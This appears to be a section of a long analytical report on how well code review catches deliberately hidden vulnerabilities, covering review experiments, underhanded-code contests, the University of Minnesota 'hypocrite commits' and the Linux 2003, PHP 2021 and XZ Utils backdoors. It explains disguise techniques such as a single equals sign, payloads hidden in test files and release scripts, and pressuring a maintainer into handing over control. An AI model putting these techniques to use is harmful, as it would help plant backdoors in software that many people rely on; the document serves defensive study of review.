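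Three people in the SQL injection group gave a different explanation for succeeding only after the warning. They said they had noticed the problem the first time but weren't sure it was a real problem. The same could happen on a mailing list, where a newcomer who correctly suspects a problem may hesitate to question a patch that a respected developer has already approved.

The warning appears to have helped, but everyone who had missed the flaw also got a second chance to read the code, so some of the 20 might have found it without the warning. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving separate groups different instructions from the start.

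In this experiment, 150 people reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write sensitive information about a user into a log file when a database operation failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break quickly. The reviewers were in four groups. The first received no instructions about security. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two were told the same and given a checklist, which had 22 questions for one group and seven for the other, all seven chosen to suit this change.

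| Instructions | Participants | Found the logging flaw | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received an instruction as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of catch rates. The catch rate roughly tripled for the weak algorithm. It rose much more steeply for the logging flaw, but the 3 percent represents one reviewer, who worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this problem.

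Even so, asking a reviewer to look for security problems can help as much as adding several reviewers. If uninstructed reviewers work independently and each has a 21 percent chance of noticing the weak algorithm, two would catch it 38 percent of the time and three would catch it 51 percent of the time. It would take four to match one reviewer who had been asked, and a project short of reviewers can ask much more easily than it can find three more.

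The checklists added no significant benefit, even though both included questions that pointed to the two flaws. A reviewer directed to the right line must still recognise what is wrong with it, and many who missed the weak algorithm said they lacked the knowledge or experience. One uninstructed participant, who knew little about cryptography, assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment. Reviewers of the old FreeBSD code may have assumed something similar.

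It is less clear that the effect would last. The participants received the instruction once, just before reviewing one change. Maintainers who saw the same reminder on every patch might soon stop noticing it, especially if they went months without finding anything. A project might benefit more from asking for a security review only on certain changes, such as those that affect how memory is released. It would need a good way to choose them, because a saboteur's patch may not look relevant to security.

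### Code written to mislead

Neither experiment by Braz and her colleagues used disguised flaws. A programmer who wants to fool the reader can do much more to hide a flaw, and public contests have collected examples. Wheeler (2020) surveyed them in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit that advises the government on security. The survey covers source code that looks harmless to a human reader but does something malicious. It excludes code that is plainly hard to understand, because a reviewer can refuse to trust it for that reason alone.

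The earliest contest Wheeler found was the Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, which he had entered. It inspired the better-known Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Entrants wrote innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour in C, the language of most of the Linux kernel. Other contests covered cryptography, web pages and the automated contracts that run on blockchains. One contest for web code drew 40 entries, 34 of them valid. Another, for the language Rust, seems to have produced none. Wheeler also lists an attempt outside the contests to alter the Linux kernel in 2003.

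Many of the examples relied on a fairly small number of mistakes that programmers in those languages already make by accident. This makes the tricks easier to anticipate, but also easier to pass off as honest errors. Many winners of the cryptography contest instead exploited highly technical cryptographic weaknesses, and Wheeler concludes that specialists need to review such code in depth. Even a very careful generalist might have no chance of seeing what was wrong.

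Wheeler himself opened one misleading program in an editor that displays comments and working code in different colours. The colours revealed the trick, but the differences were subtle and he did not notice them.

The contests show that people can disguise bugs convincingly in many languages. They do not provide a catch rate, because the organisers judged the programs and did not count how many reviewers each one deceived. The Underhanded C Contest's website also focuses on winners and runners-up, which may be more polished than typical attempts, although the organisers of several other contests published far more of the entries. Many entrants could also write a whole program around the trick, whereas a stranger sending a small fix to the kernel has to work with other people's code and give a believable reason for changing it. The Pvote bugs were closer to that situation, because Yee had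 written an honest program before the bugs were added.

### How close these tests come to kernel review

| Experiment | Reviewers | Size of code | Told to look for flaws? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-a-Vote, 2004 | Pairs of graduate students | About 2,000 lines | Yes | At least one of two pairs found every flaw except one |
| Pvote, 2007 | Security experts | 100 lines within a program of 460 | Yes, and told where | The best reviewer found two of three bugs, and nobody found the hard one |
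| Web application, 2013 | 30 hired developers | One small application | Yes | Nobody found all seven vulnerabilities |
| Unchecked input, 2021 | 146 online participants | About 140 lines | Only after the first review | 65% found the familiar flaw at first, and 21% the less familiar one |
| Security instructions, 2022 | 150 online participants | 160 lines | Three groups of four | Between 3% and 21% found each flaw without the instruction, and between 46% and 68% with it |

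Of these experiments, the Pvote review most closely resembles sabotage. The reviewers were experts, the flaws were deliberate, and the people answering questions about the code might have been lying. But the reviewers were told that a particular 100 lines contained a planted bug, a warning that kernel maintainers don't get. The same experts would probably have found fewer of the flaws if they had been checking an ordinary update to Pvote without that warning.

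The two online experiments look more like a maintainer's daily work. Participants saw a proposed change beside the old code and commented on it, and some had no reason to expect a vulnerability. But they could see the whole problem on the page, while a reviewer had to read code outside the patch to catch CVE-2019-12819. Their task was easier in this respect, which makes the low catch rates for the unchecked quantity and the logging flaw striking.

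Hack-a-Vote resembles a search for a flaw already in the program more than a review of a new patch. Kernel reviewers can see exactly which lines have changed, an advantage the students did not have. However, a patch's author also supplies a plausible reason for each change, and reviewers have no correct version of the patch to compare it with. The developers in the 2013 experiment also examined an existing application, and they were looking for well-known kinds of mistakes.

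Kernel reviewers have some advantages over the online participants. An experienced maintainer knows the surrounding code, whereas the participants were seeing theirs for the first time. Maintainers also have to deal with the consequences of a bad patch. Braz and colleagues accept that higher stakes make reviewers more attentive, so their results may not hold for developers working on their own projects. Someone who has spent years fixing memory errors in C is also likely to recognise a use-after-free more readily than a web developer recognises a flaw in cryptography.

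Specialist maintainers would therefore probably notice an undisguised flaw that is visible in the patch more often than the participants did, 21 percent of whom noticed the unchecked quantity. This is much less certain when the flaw depends on code elsewhere and its author has prepared an innocent explanation. The Pvote experts missed such a bug, or at least one that was similarly hard to find, in a program small enough to read in full.

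All of these reviewers had agreed to take part in a study. To find out how maintainers treat a disguised flaw during their normal work, a researcher would have to send them one without telling them beforehand.

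## The University of Minnesota patches and the re-review that followed

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would catch deliberately hidden vulnerabilities. They used invented accounts to email maintainers "hypocrite commits", small fixes intended to also introduce memory errors. Wu and Lu reported that maintainers approved three flawed patches, which the pair then withdrew, but a group of senior kernel developers later concluded that reviewers had approved none of them.

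### Five patches from two false names

*Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest public account. Its ten authors were members of the Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports kernel development. By then, Wu and Lu had identified five patches sent from their false accounts, and the board described how maintainers had responded to each.

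| Sent in 2020 | Name on the patch | First reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | James Bond | None | The maintainer ignored it |
| 9 August | James Bond | After 7 hours | Maintainers rejected it as a copy of an earlier bad patch |
| 20 August | George Acosta | After 7 days | The maintainer accepted it, and it was correct |
| 20 August, half an hour later | George Acosta | After 4.5 hours | A reviewer called it incorrect and suggested changes |
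| 21 August | James Bond | After 6 days | The maintainer called it incorrect and suggested changes |

The researchers apparently sent the 4 August patch under the false name by mistake. They say they meant it as an ordinary fix but had already set up their computer to use that name. The board found this plausible because the group had sent a fuller version of the same fix in June under a real name. By the time the responsible maintainer reached the August version, kernel developers knew that "James Bond" was not a real contributor.

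Maintainers quickly rejected the patch of 9 August, but they had the advantage of having seen a similar bad patch before. Zhang (2019) had proposed that one in May 2019, in *consolemap*, to fix a supposed memory leak. Kees Cook gave it a Reviewed-by tag, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who also maintains the stable kernels, signed it off. A developer later reverted the change, explaining in *Revert "consolemap"* that the original code had no such leak and that the fix had created one. The August patch, from "James Bond" (2020), altered the same function in much the same way. According to the board, the earlier patch had inspired a conference talk.

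Zhang's patch is almost certainly the one the researchers copied. If so, reviewers missed the error the first time and caught it the second time, when it was already well known. The rejection shows that a maintainer's memory is valuable, but it is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat an unfamiliar flaw.

The first patch of 20 August added one line, an error message for users. The maintainer, Xu, replied only "Patch applied. Thanks." in the email thread *crypto* (Xu, 2020). The sender then wrote back about "a small potential issue", and Xu said, correctly, that the change was acceptable. According to the board, the researchers had tried to write a harmful patch but misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked.

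### Two accounts that do not fit together

In December 2020, after other researchers had criticised the project, Wu and Lu (2020) gave their own version in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They said they had sent three incorrect patches, each changing fewer than five lines. By their account, whenever a maintainer replied with something like "looks good", they immediately pointed out the bug, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct one. They said maintainers had agreed in all three cases and that no incorrect patch had entered any Linux source tree.

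By that account, reviewers missed all three flaws, but according to the board they missed none, because the only patch they approved was correct. Mason and colleagues could not explain why the researchers' paper counted that patch as incorrect.

The emails support the board on this point. They also show that the researchers' safeguard was weaker than Wu and Lu described. It relied on a maintainer approving the patch first and applying it later, but Xu did both in one message. The sender raised the supposed problem more than 18 hours later. If the patch had been harmful, it would already have been in Xu's tree. The patch stayed in the kernel until the following spring, when Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *Revert "crypto"*, asked for its removal because the contributor had used a false name.

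The two accounts also differ on the corrections. Wu and Lu said they had supplied a proper fix each time. The board said the sender of the second patch of 20 August ignored the reviewer's suggestions and submitted nothing more in that area.

The university largely accepted the board's version. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department said that the experiment consisted of four patches, one of them valid. This count leaves out the patch of 4 August. The department also said that none of the four had made it past review, but the valid one had. Cook, who had posted the board's report, thanked the researchers for the apology and for clarifying the count.

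Wu and Lu may have mistaken some replies for approval. A reviewer who agrees that a bug exists but suggests a better way to fix it supports the patch's aim without approving the patch. This would explain how the same emails could look like approval to one side and rejection to the other, though neither side has confirmed it.

It is also unclear how many of the hidden flaws reviewers noticed. The problem with the 2019 patch was a memory error, so the maintainers who rejected its copy probably knew what was wrong with it. The board says only that reviewers found the last two patches incorrect. The reviewers may have seen the memory error or objected to something else in the fix.

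Either objection keeps that version out of the kernel. But if the reviewer objected to something other than the flaw, the sender can fix that and submit a second version with the flaw still in it. The August patches did not test this, because one sender never replied to the suggestions and the other admitted the mistake and apologised.

### The ban

The experiment caused little trouble on the kernel mailing lists until the following April, when maintainers mistook an honest patch for another attack. Edge (2021) reports in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that on 6 April Aditya Pakki, who had worked with Wu and Lu on earlier papers, posted a change to NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One developer questioned it the next day, and another rejected it the day after.

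On 20 April Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop sending patches he knew were invalid. Pakki replied that he had based them on the output of a new bug-finding program, whose "sensitivity is obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman did not believe him. He asked maintainers to reject patches from the university's email addresses unless the sender could prove a fix was valid. He also proposed undoing 190 earlier patches and set aside another 68 for manual checking. Some of the university's patches had already reached the stable kernels.

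The university later said that Pakki's patch and four others sent on the same day were superfluous and of poor quality, but that the researchers had sent them in good faith. The board accepted that there had been no new experiment. Maintainers had therefore correctly judged the patches to be poor but misjudged why they were sent. Their suspicion was understandable, since members of the same group had deceived them eight months earlier. The episode also shows that the difficulty of proving intent affects honest contributors, who may be unable to prove that a mistake was not sabotage.

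The ban on university addresses would also not have stopped any of the experiment's patches, which came from Gmail accounts under false names. Edge pointed out that researchers could use other addresses. He also suggested that a maintainer might look less closely at a simple bug fix from a university address, so the ban at least removed that advantage.

Both sides then made claims about the older patches that proved too strong. Kroah-Hartman noted that developers had already reverted or fixed some of them and took this as proof that the submissions were "almost universally wrong". The researchers said in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that, as far as they could tell, all 190 had been correct when submitted. *A statement on the UMN mess* (Corbet, 2021) reported the advisory board's more cautious early view that the vast majority of the university's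 patches had been in good faith.

Even so, Kroah-Hartman's 29 April notice described commits from the university's addresses as submitted in "bad faith". Cook later called the wording "sub-optimal" and said it should have separated deliberate flaws from accidental ones. Another kernel developer, Pavel Machek, had asked whether the community also owed the university an apology.

The episode made some maintainers warier of strangers. Guenter Roeck told Lu that he was now much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes from people he did not know, nearly all of whom are honest.

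### What the second reading found

The board and other kernel developers re-reviewed 435 commits. These included patches that the university's researchers had sent from other email addresses, and a few old ones by people outside the group. David A. Wheeler, in a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for helping. The re-review took about two weeks.

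| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect, and still in need of a fix | 39 |
| Incorrect, but other developers had already fixed or undone them | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the kernel no longer contained the code | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problem | 9 |
| Incorrect, and undone at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 commits in the second row include the error message from "George Acosta", which was correct but came from a false name. Without it, the number of honest patches that maintainers had accepted and that proved wrong is

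38 + 25 + 1 = 64 out of 434, or about 15 percent.

Leaving out the 21 old or irrelevant commits raises the figure only slightly, to 15.5 percent. Either way, most of the patches were correct, but some were wrong.

Of the 64 faulty patches, 38 were not fixed until the re-review, although most of the group's patches had been in the kernel for one to three years. Before the re-review, 387 of the honest patches appeared sound, and reviewers found a problem in about one in ten of them. That is a high rate for code that maintainers had already accepted. The reviewers had the advantage of knowing that something might be wrong, unlike the maintainers who first handled these patches. A similar prompt had helped participants in one of the online experiments.

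The board counted any error that needed correcting, so not all 64 are vulnerabilities. Many of the group's patches changed how the kernel releases memory or other resources after an operation fails, as did the patch that caused CVE-2019-12819.

The 15 percent figure is also not a catch rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many of the group's faulty patches maintainers had rejected, but the re-review covered only accepted patches. The catch rate would be 50 percent if maintainers had rejected 64 faulty patches, but 14 percent if they had rejected ten.

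The figure also doesn't show that the university's patches were unusually bad. Many came from projects that searched the kernel automatically for one type of bug, and researchers who send a hundred similar fixes may understand each piece of code less well than its regular developers do. But few patches from anyone receive a second review like this one. A fair comparison would have required the same reviewers to check several hundred small fixes from other contributors, preferably without knowing who wrote them.

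Such a re-review takes too much developer time to become routine. Linux 7.3 contains about 43 times as many changes as the re-review covered. At the same pace, 85 developers would need about 20 months to re-read that one release, many times the length of a development cycle.

The re-review led Kroah-Hartman to submit changes during the development of Linux 5.13 that reverted or corrected the faulty patches, according to a Phoronix report that Slashdot reposted as *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches*.

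### Did the process work?

The board concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that the process had "worked as intended". Taking its account as correct, reviewers stopped three flawed patches out of three. That is a good result, but three patches are far too few to support a catch rate. If the true rate were 56.6 percent, the baseline for accidental use-after-free bugs, reviewers would still stop all three

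0.566³ = 0.18, or 18 percent of the time.

If reviewers caught all three flawed patches, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 29 percent to 100 percent. If Wu and Lu were right that all three won approval, the interval runs from zero to about 71 percent. These ranges overlap a great deal. A process that catches half of all flawed patches will catch three in a row one time in eight, and miss three in a row equally often. The dispute over what happened in August 2020 therefore matters less for estimating the catch rate than it might seem.

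The three patches were also a poor sample. One copied a known mistake, and without it the result is two out of two, which is compatible with any detection rate above about 16 percent. Another came from "James Bond" 11 days after some developers had realised that the name was false. If its reviewer knew this, he had an unusual reason for caution.

The re-review is better evidence than the researchers' own experiment for their more general claim that reviewers can miss a hidden flaw. Maintainers accepted all 64 faulty patches without catching the errors, and the patches would have looked the same if a saboteur had sent them. However, the board did not say how many of the errors would have been useful in an attack.

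The board's members had a stake in the result because they were assessing their own community's work. Kroah-Hartman and Cook had also approved the 2019 patch that the experiment apparently copied. But the board published its finding for each commit, including the 38 that embarrassed the maintainers, so outsiders could check its work. Wu and Lu had a stake too, since their paper was more striking if maintainers had approved the flawed patches.

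In the comments on Edge's article, wtarreau gave a practical reason why maintainers don't examine every fix more deeply. To check whether a reported bug is real, a reviewer has to repeat the analysis the author supposedly did. If everyone who handled a patch did this, he argued, kernel development would almost stop. Maintainers instead place some trust in contributors, who put their reputations at risk. This works well when contributors have a reputation to lose, but someone using an invented name risks very little.

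### The missing comparison

Even with many more flawed patches, rejections alone would not have shown that maintainers noticed the flaws, because maintainers also reject honest patches. They may think a fix is unnecessary, dislike its style or want the author to put it somewhere else. If they turned down 60 percent of small fixes from strangers for such reasons, they would reject three flawed patches in a row 22 percent of the time without noticing any flaw.

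Wu and Lu could have dealt with this by adding a control group of correct patches, about as long as the flawed ones, from equally unknown senders and for similar parts of the kernel. Ideally, they would have randomly assigned maintainers to receive one kind or the other. The difference between the two rejection rates would then show the effect of the flaws. If maintainers rejected 90 percent of the flawed patches and 60 percent of the correct ones, the flaws would account for the extra 30 points. Reviewers would have noticed the flaw in three-quarters of the patches they would otherwise have accepted (30 out of 40).

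The experiment accidentally included one correct patch. Maintainers accepted it and rejected the three flawed ones, but they would have gotten the same result a quarter of the time by accepting one of the four at random.

A useful study would have to be much larger. Estimating a catch rate near 50 percent to within 10 points either way takes about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 flawed patches,

and a similar number of correct ones for comparison. The researchers would also have to record whether each reviewer identified the flaw or objected to something else. That would take up far more of maintainers' time than the original experiment did, and the original was already too much for many of them.

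The objections were mainly about consent. Wu and Lu did not consult the university's ethics board first because they believed they were studying a process, not people. The board later agreed and gave them an exemption, but Wu and Lu apologised for not asking beforehand and for wasting maintainers' time. Several researchers had complained to the conference that accepted the paper. One of them, commenting on LWN, argued that taking people's time through deception harms them, and that such research needs either informed consent or close independent oversight. Another commenter thought this exaggerated and compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. A third replied that someone senior at the company has normally approved those emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, the foundation wanted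 future ethics reviews of experiments on people to ensure their consent. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021, and the dispute probably explains why nobody seems to have openly repeated the test.

Researchers could run a similar test with consent. Maintainers could volunteer to receive test patches at some point over the next year without being told when, and a colleague outside the study could make sure that no flawed patch was merged. The volunteers would probably be more alert than usual, at least at first, so the result would overstate the normal catch rate. Sending each volunteer only a few test patches over a long period would reduce this effect, but the study would then need many volunteers to include enough test patches for a useful result. The advisory board proposed working with researchers on a guide to good practice for studies of the kernel community, which could set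 terms for such a test.

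## Real attempts to insert backdoors, and what exposed them

Attackers have also tried to plant backdoors in real projects. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a program's protections. Attacks on Linux in 2003, PHP in 2021 and XZ Utils in 2024 left enough public evidence to establish whether a reviewer could have rejected the malicious code, what exposed it, and how long that took.

### Linux, 2003: an edited copy

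In 2003 kernel developers kept the official source in a version-control program called BitKeeper. The company behind BitKeeper also published a copy for people who preferred an older program, CVS. On 4 November somebody edited the CVS copy directly, adding two lines to one of the kernel's core files. The log listed the author as David Miller, a trusted developer, who denied making the change.

The lines seemed to check whether the current user was the administrator. In the C language, `==` compares two values, while `=` replaces the first with the second. The attacker had used `=`, so the code made the user the administrator instead. It did so only when a program called the function with an unusual pair of options, which ordinary programs had no reason to use.

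An automatic check found the edit. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, explained that his company's computers exported the official source every night and compared it with the public copy, and one file didn't match. The new entries in that file's log also lacked the usual pointer to an official change. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* describes this as a pointer to a record of approval. McVoy corrected the public copy within roughly a day of the edit.

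McVoy then suspected a break-in but had not recognised the backdoor, and he told the kernel mailing list that it was "not a big deal". Another developer was curious and asked what the changed lines were. Ten minutes after McVoy posted them, a reader replied that they looked odd. Fifteen minutes later, Chad Kitching wrote that they looked like an attempt to backdoor the kernel. McVoy agreed and admitted he had missed it.

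The comparison therefore exposed the change, and readers quickly worked out its purpose. However, they had only two lines to read and knew that an unidentified person had inserted them. McVoy knew this too and still missed the single equals sign, perhaps because he was concentrating on how the edit had got in.

Wheeler cites an observation that this trick was one of a few that dominated the Underhanded C Contest. A contributor who submitted the same lines as a patch could have claimed the equals sign was a typo, but in this case the false name and the direct edit made that excuse implausible.

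Nobody had reviewed the two lines, because the attacker had bypassed the normal process. Torvalds said the lines could not have reached an official release. The people whose BitKeeper changes he merged did not use the CVS copy, and he said he would certainly read any emailed patch to a core file and expect an explanation. McVoy was less confident, because a developer working from the altered copy might have sent in the lines without realising it.

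iabervon (2003), a commenter on LWN, thought this was the main danger (*An attempt to backdoor the kernel*). The commenter wrote that Torvalds checked patches fairly thoroughly but would probably miss a couple of harmless-looking lines in a larger set of similar changes. The commenter also expected that investigators would trace the backdoor only as far as the innocent developer. Torvalds never received the lines, so neither prediction was tested.

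### PHP, 2021: malicious code in plain view

PHP is a programming language that many websites use. Late on 27 March 2021, Pacific time, an attacker added a change to its official source code under the name of its creator, Rasmus Lerdorf. The attacker described the change as a typo fix. It would have let an outsider run code on a website by sending an ordinary web request in which one part began with a particular word.

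People found the PHP backdoor by reading the code change. According to WeLiveSecurity (2021), three contributors noticed it first. One of them, Michael Voříšek, asked what the code did, and another, Jake Birchall, explained it. DevStyler quotes Nikita Popov, a PHP maintainer, as saying that developers found the change "a couple of hours" after it went in, during routine review of recent changes. He called it "rather obviously malicious". PHP (2021) announced that the change had never reached users.

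Popov undid the change and revoked Lerdorf's access because he assumed someone had stolen Lerdorf's account. About 12 hours after the first change, the attacker added another, this time under Popov's name.

In a later message to PHP's developers, Popov wrote that revoking Lerdorf's access had not really made sense, because anyone able to add changes could have done so under a false name. The access logs showed password logins through a route Popov had not known the server offered, rather than the server takeover he had suspected. The attacker had tried only a few usernames before getting in, which made him think that PHP's user database might have leaked.

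This is the clearest success for human readers among the three attacks. They did not trust the change's description as a trivial typo fix, even though PHP's creator was named as its author. But they read the code after it had entered the official source, so this was not code review in the strict sense, and they would have caught it too late if PHP had published a release in the few hours before they found it.

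The attacker had also disguised the commit message much better than the code. Any PHP developer who read the changed line could see what it did. The special word was "zerodium", the name of a company that buys information about security flaws. Its chief executive denied any involvement. Such a conspicuous word was a poor choice for keeping a backdoor secret for months, so the attacker may have wanted attention or may not have expected the change to last.

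### XZ Utils: how Jia Tan became a maintainer

The attackers behind the XZ backdoor were much more patient. XZ Utils is a widely used package for compressing data. Lasse Collin designed its file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the package as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from public emails and the project's history.

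A person using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the XZ mailing list in October 2021, and several more over the following months. In April 2022, somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of these patches was still waiting, though Collin, the maintainer, had already accepted four others. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone was maintaining a related version of XZ.

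Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The complaints became harsher. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer, and Ens suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems. By the end of June he called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Many of the email addresses involved in the campaign had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. Whoever controlled them had found that Collin had too much work, then pressured him and offered a solution. He had good reasons to accept, since Jia Tan had been helping for months with useful patches.

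By 30 December 2022, 14 months after sending the first patch, Jia Tan could add changes to the project directly. A co-maintainer did not need anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Jia Tan published their first XZ release in March 2023.

Jia Tan was probably a false name, like those the Minnesota researchers used, but whoever used it had contributed good work for more than two years. Trust based on a contributor's record is much weaker protection against someone willing to build a record in order to abuse that trust.

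### Where reviewers would not have looked

Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hidden in two compressed test files. XZ needs many such files to check that it handles both valid and damaged data. According to a project note written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of them by hand, and there was no source more readable than the files themselves. A reviewer who opened the new files would have seen data that looked meaningless, as it normally does in such files.

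Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, remarked that none of the tests in that version used the new files, which a reviewer might have seen as a warning sign. According to Collin's later review notes on the XZ project's website, Tukaani, however, the test script automatically tried to decompress the files in that directory, so adding a file also added a test. The new files therefore fitted the project's normal practice better than Freund's remark suggests.

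The files did nothing by themselves. A modified script had to extract the hidden code and insert it during the XZ build. Jia Tan put that script only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download. Release archives often contain build scripts that are not in the project's public source history, so one more was not suspicious. A reviewer who read every change in the repository would not have seen the script that activated the backdoor, but someone who compared the archive's script with the standard version could have found the difference.

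One visible change did mention the script, by adding its name to the list of files the version-control system ignores. Collin later checked this change and judged it correct, because the usual build tools create a file with that name along with several similar ones.

Jia Tan published the first release with the backdoor on 24 February. Debian added the release to its "unstable" version two days later and to its "testing" version on 5 March. It also reached the beta of Fedora 40 and, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives new software continuously. The people who packaged XZ for these systems had a chance to inspect it, but they were importing an official release from a known maintainer.

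In early March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how a running program uses memory, began reporting errors caused by the backdoor on Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March as a distraction. The next day, Jia Tan fixed the errors by replacing the two test files, saying that the new versions would be easier to reproduce.

Unlike the Pvote reviewers, the people who reported the Valgrind errors had no warning that the programmer might lie to them. They had found a fault in the backdoor, but the person best placed to explain it was Jia Tan, who had caused it and used their reports to fix it.

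### How Andres Freund found the backdoor

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not use XZ directly, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded XZ's library. The attacker could then send hidden commands to an affected machine and run programs on it without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, was measuring software performance on a Debian machine that he wanted as idle as possible. In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he said he noticed OpenSSH using a surprising amount of processor time on logins that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. He traced the activity to XZ's library, but his tools could not identify the code responsible. He then remembered a strange Valgrind error from a few weeks earlier.

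The delay was short. Freund measured a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it, and said he had not noticed the difference when logging in himself. He had seen the slow search that the backdoor made through the program's memory each time OpenSSH started.

He first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the same code in the official XZ releases. On 28 March he privately alerted Debian and other distributions, and he published his findings the next day, about five weeks after the first release with the backdoor.

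Freund and others had to read the hidden script and the code it inserted to investigate the backdoor, but he began reading because a machine was behaving strangely. He said the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences." He also described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer (someone who works out what a program does without its source), although he knew a great deal about measuring performance. He was doing unrelated work when he found the backdoor, which several distributions had missed.

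### The changes that Collin and others accepted

Most of Jia Tan's contributions were readable source code, and Collin had seen much of it at the time. After the attack, he went back through the work Jia Tan had done between December 2022 and March 2024. He published his finished notes on 29 May 2024, two months after Freund's warning.

He judged nearly all of the changes acceptable. Writing under his GitHub username, Larhzu (2024), he said that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping only eight commits. That count leaves out some suspicious changes, but it shows that little of the visible work carried the backdoor.

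The notes also show that Collin had been an active reviewer. He had fixed a memory leak, reverted a change he disliked, and argued with Jia Tan about how to write other parts. But in early 2023 he approved a minor fix that introduced a bug, which he didn't find until November. Nothing suggests that the bug was deliberate. Jia Tan was therefore working with someone who knew the code extremely well and often found mistakes in it.

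Another accepted change helped the attack without containing a flaw. In June 2023, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" sent patches that made XZ choose the fastest version of a calculation at startup. Collin merged them and then revised the code. The backdoor later used this feature to take control while a program was still loading. A reviewer looking for errors would have had no reason to reject the patches, which could have been a genuine improvement. Jansen came under suspicion mainly because he reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the new release.

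A much smaller change is the best example of a hidden flaw that passed ordinary review. In February 2024 Jia Tan changed how XZ checked for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access. The change included a stray full stop that made a small test program fail, so the build always treated Landlock as unavailable and left the protection out.

The project's history lists Collin as the committer of this change. The *Timeline* says Jia Tan could have forged his name, but that Collin more likely missed the full stop. Collin's notes support this, because he found no signs of forged names and remembered discussing the need for a fix with Jia Tan. So an experienced maintainer apparently read a short, deliberately broken change and accepted it.

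He removed the full stop only after Freund's discovery gave him a reason to distrust Jia Tan's work. Evan Boehs's *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* describes him undoing the "sneaky period" soon after the discovery, so it had been in place for about a month. The full stop was not part of the OpenSSH backdoor, and nobody has established what the attacker planned to do with it.

In late 2021, the Jia Tan account had also proposed a patch to libarchive, a separate library that reads and writes archive files. The patch was supposed to improve an error message, but it also replaced a function that removes potentially harmful characters from printed text with one that doesn't. The project accepted the patch and restored the safer function after the XZ attack became public, more than two years later. The weakness was fairly minor, and it may have been a test of how carefully the project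 reviewed patches, or a mistake by someone who didn't yet know why the safer function was there.

Knowing about the attack also led people to raise false alarms. They speculated about the time zones recorded in the project's history and about a change that shortened its instructions for reporting security problems. Collin explained that he and Jia Tan had sometimes agreed to record work under the other's name, and that he had himself asked for simpler reporting forms.

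The attack might also have given Jia Tan more influence over Linux. On 20 March 2024, eight days before Freund alerted Debian, Collin sent kernel developers patches that listed himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the kernel's own XZ code. The *Timeline* finds no sign that Collin meant harm. In a message archived by Openwall (2024), Ivan Delalande asked for extra scrutiny of those patches as soon as he read Freund's report. Collin later said that the separate version of XZ for small systems, which the kernel uses, had never contained anything malicious.

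### The attacks nobody has found

| What exposed it | Case | Did anyone approve the code beforehand? | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic comparison with the official source | Linux, 2003 | No, the attacker edited a copy | About a day |
| Reading soon after the code went in | PHP, first change | No, the attacker had a password | A couple of hours |
| Unexpected processor use | XZ backdoor | No, Jia Tan could add code and publish releases | About five weeks |
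| Rereading after the XZ discovery | XZ's Landlock check | Yes, apparently Collin | About a month |
| Rereading after the XZ discovery | libarchive, if deliberate | Yes | More than two years |

No reviewer stopped the code in any of these cases before the project accepted it. But the table can include only attacks that somebody recognised, so the catch rate for real attacks may still be above zero. A maintainer who rejects a hidden vulnerability will usually take it for a mistake. Backdoors that nobody has found are also missing from the table.

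The effect can be large in either direction. Let *c* be the catch rate, *r* the chance that maintainers recognise a rejected patch as an attack, and *d* the chance that somebody eventually discovers a backdoor that got in. Among the attacks that become known, the share that review stopped is

*cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)*d*).

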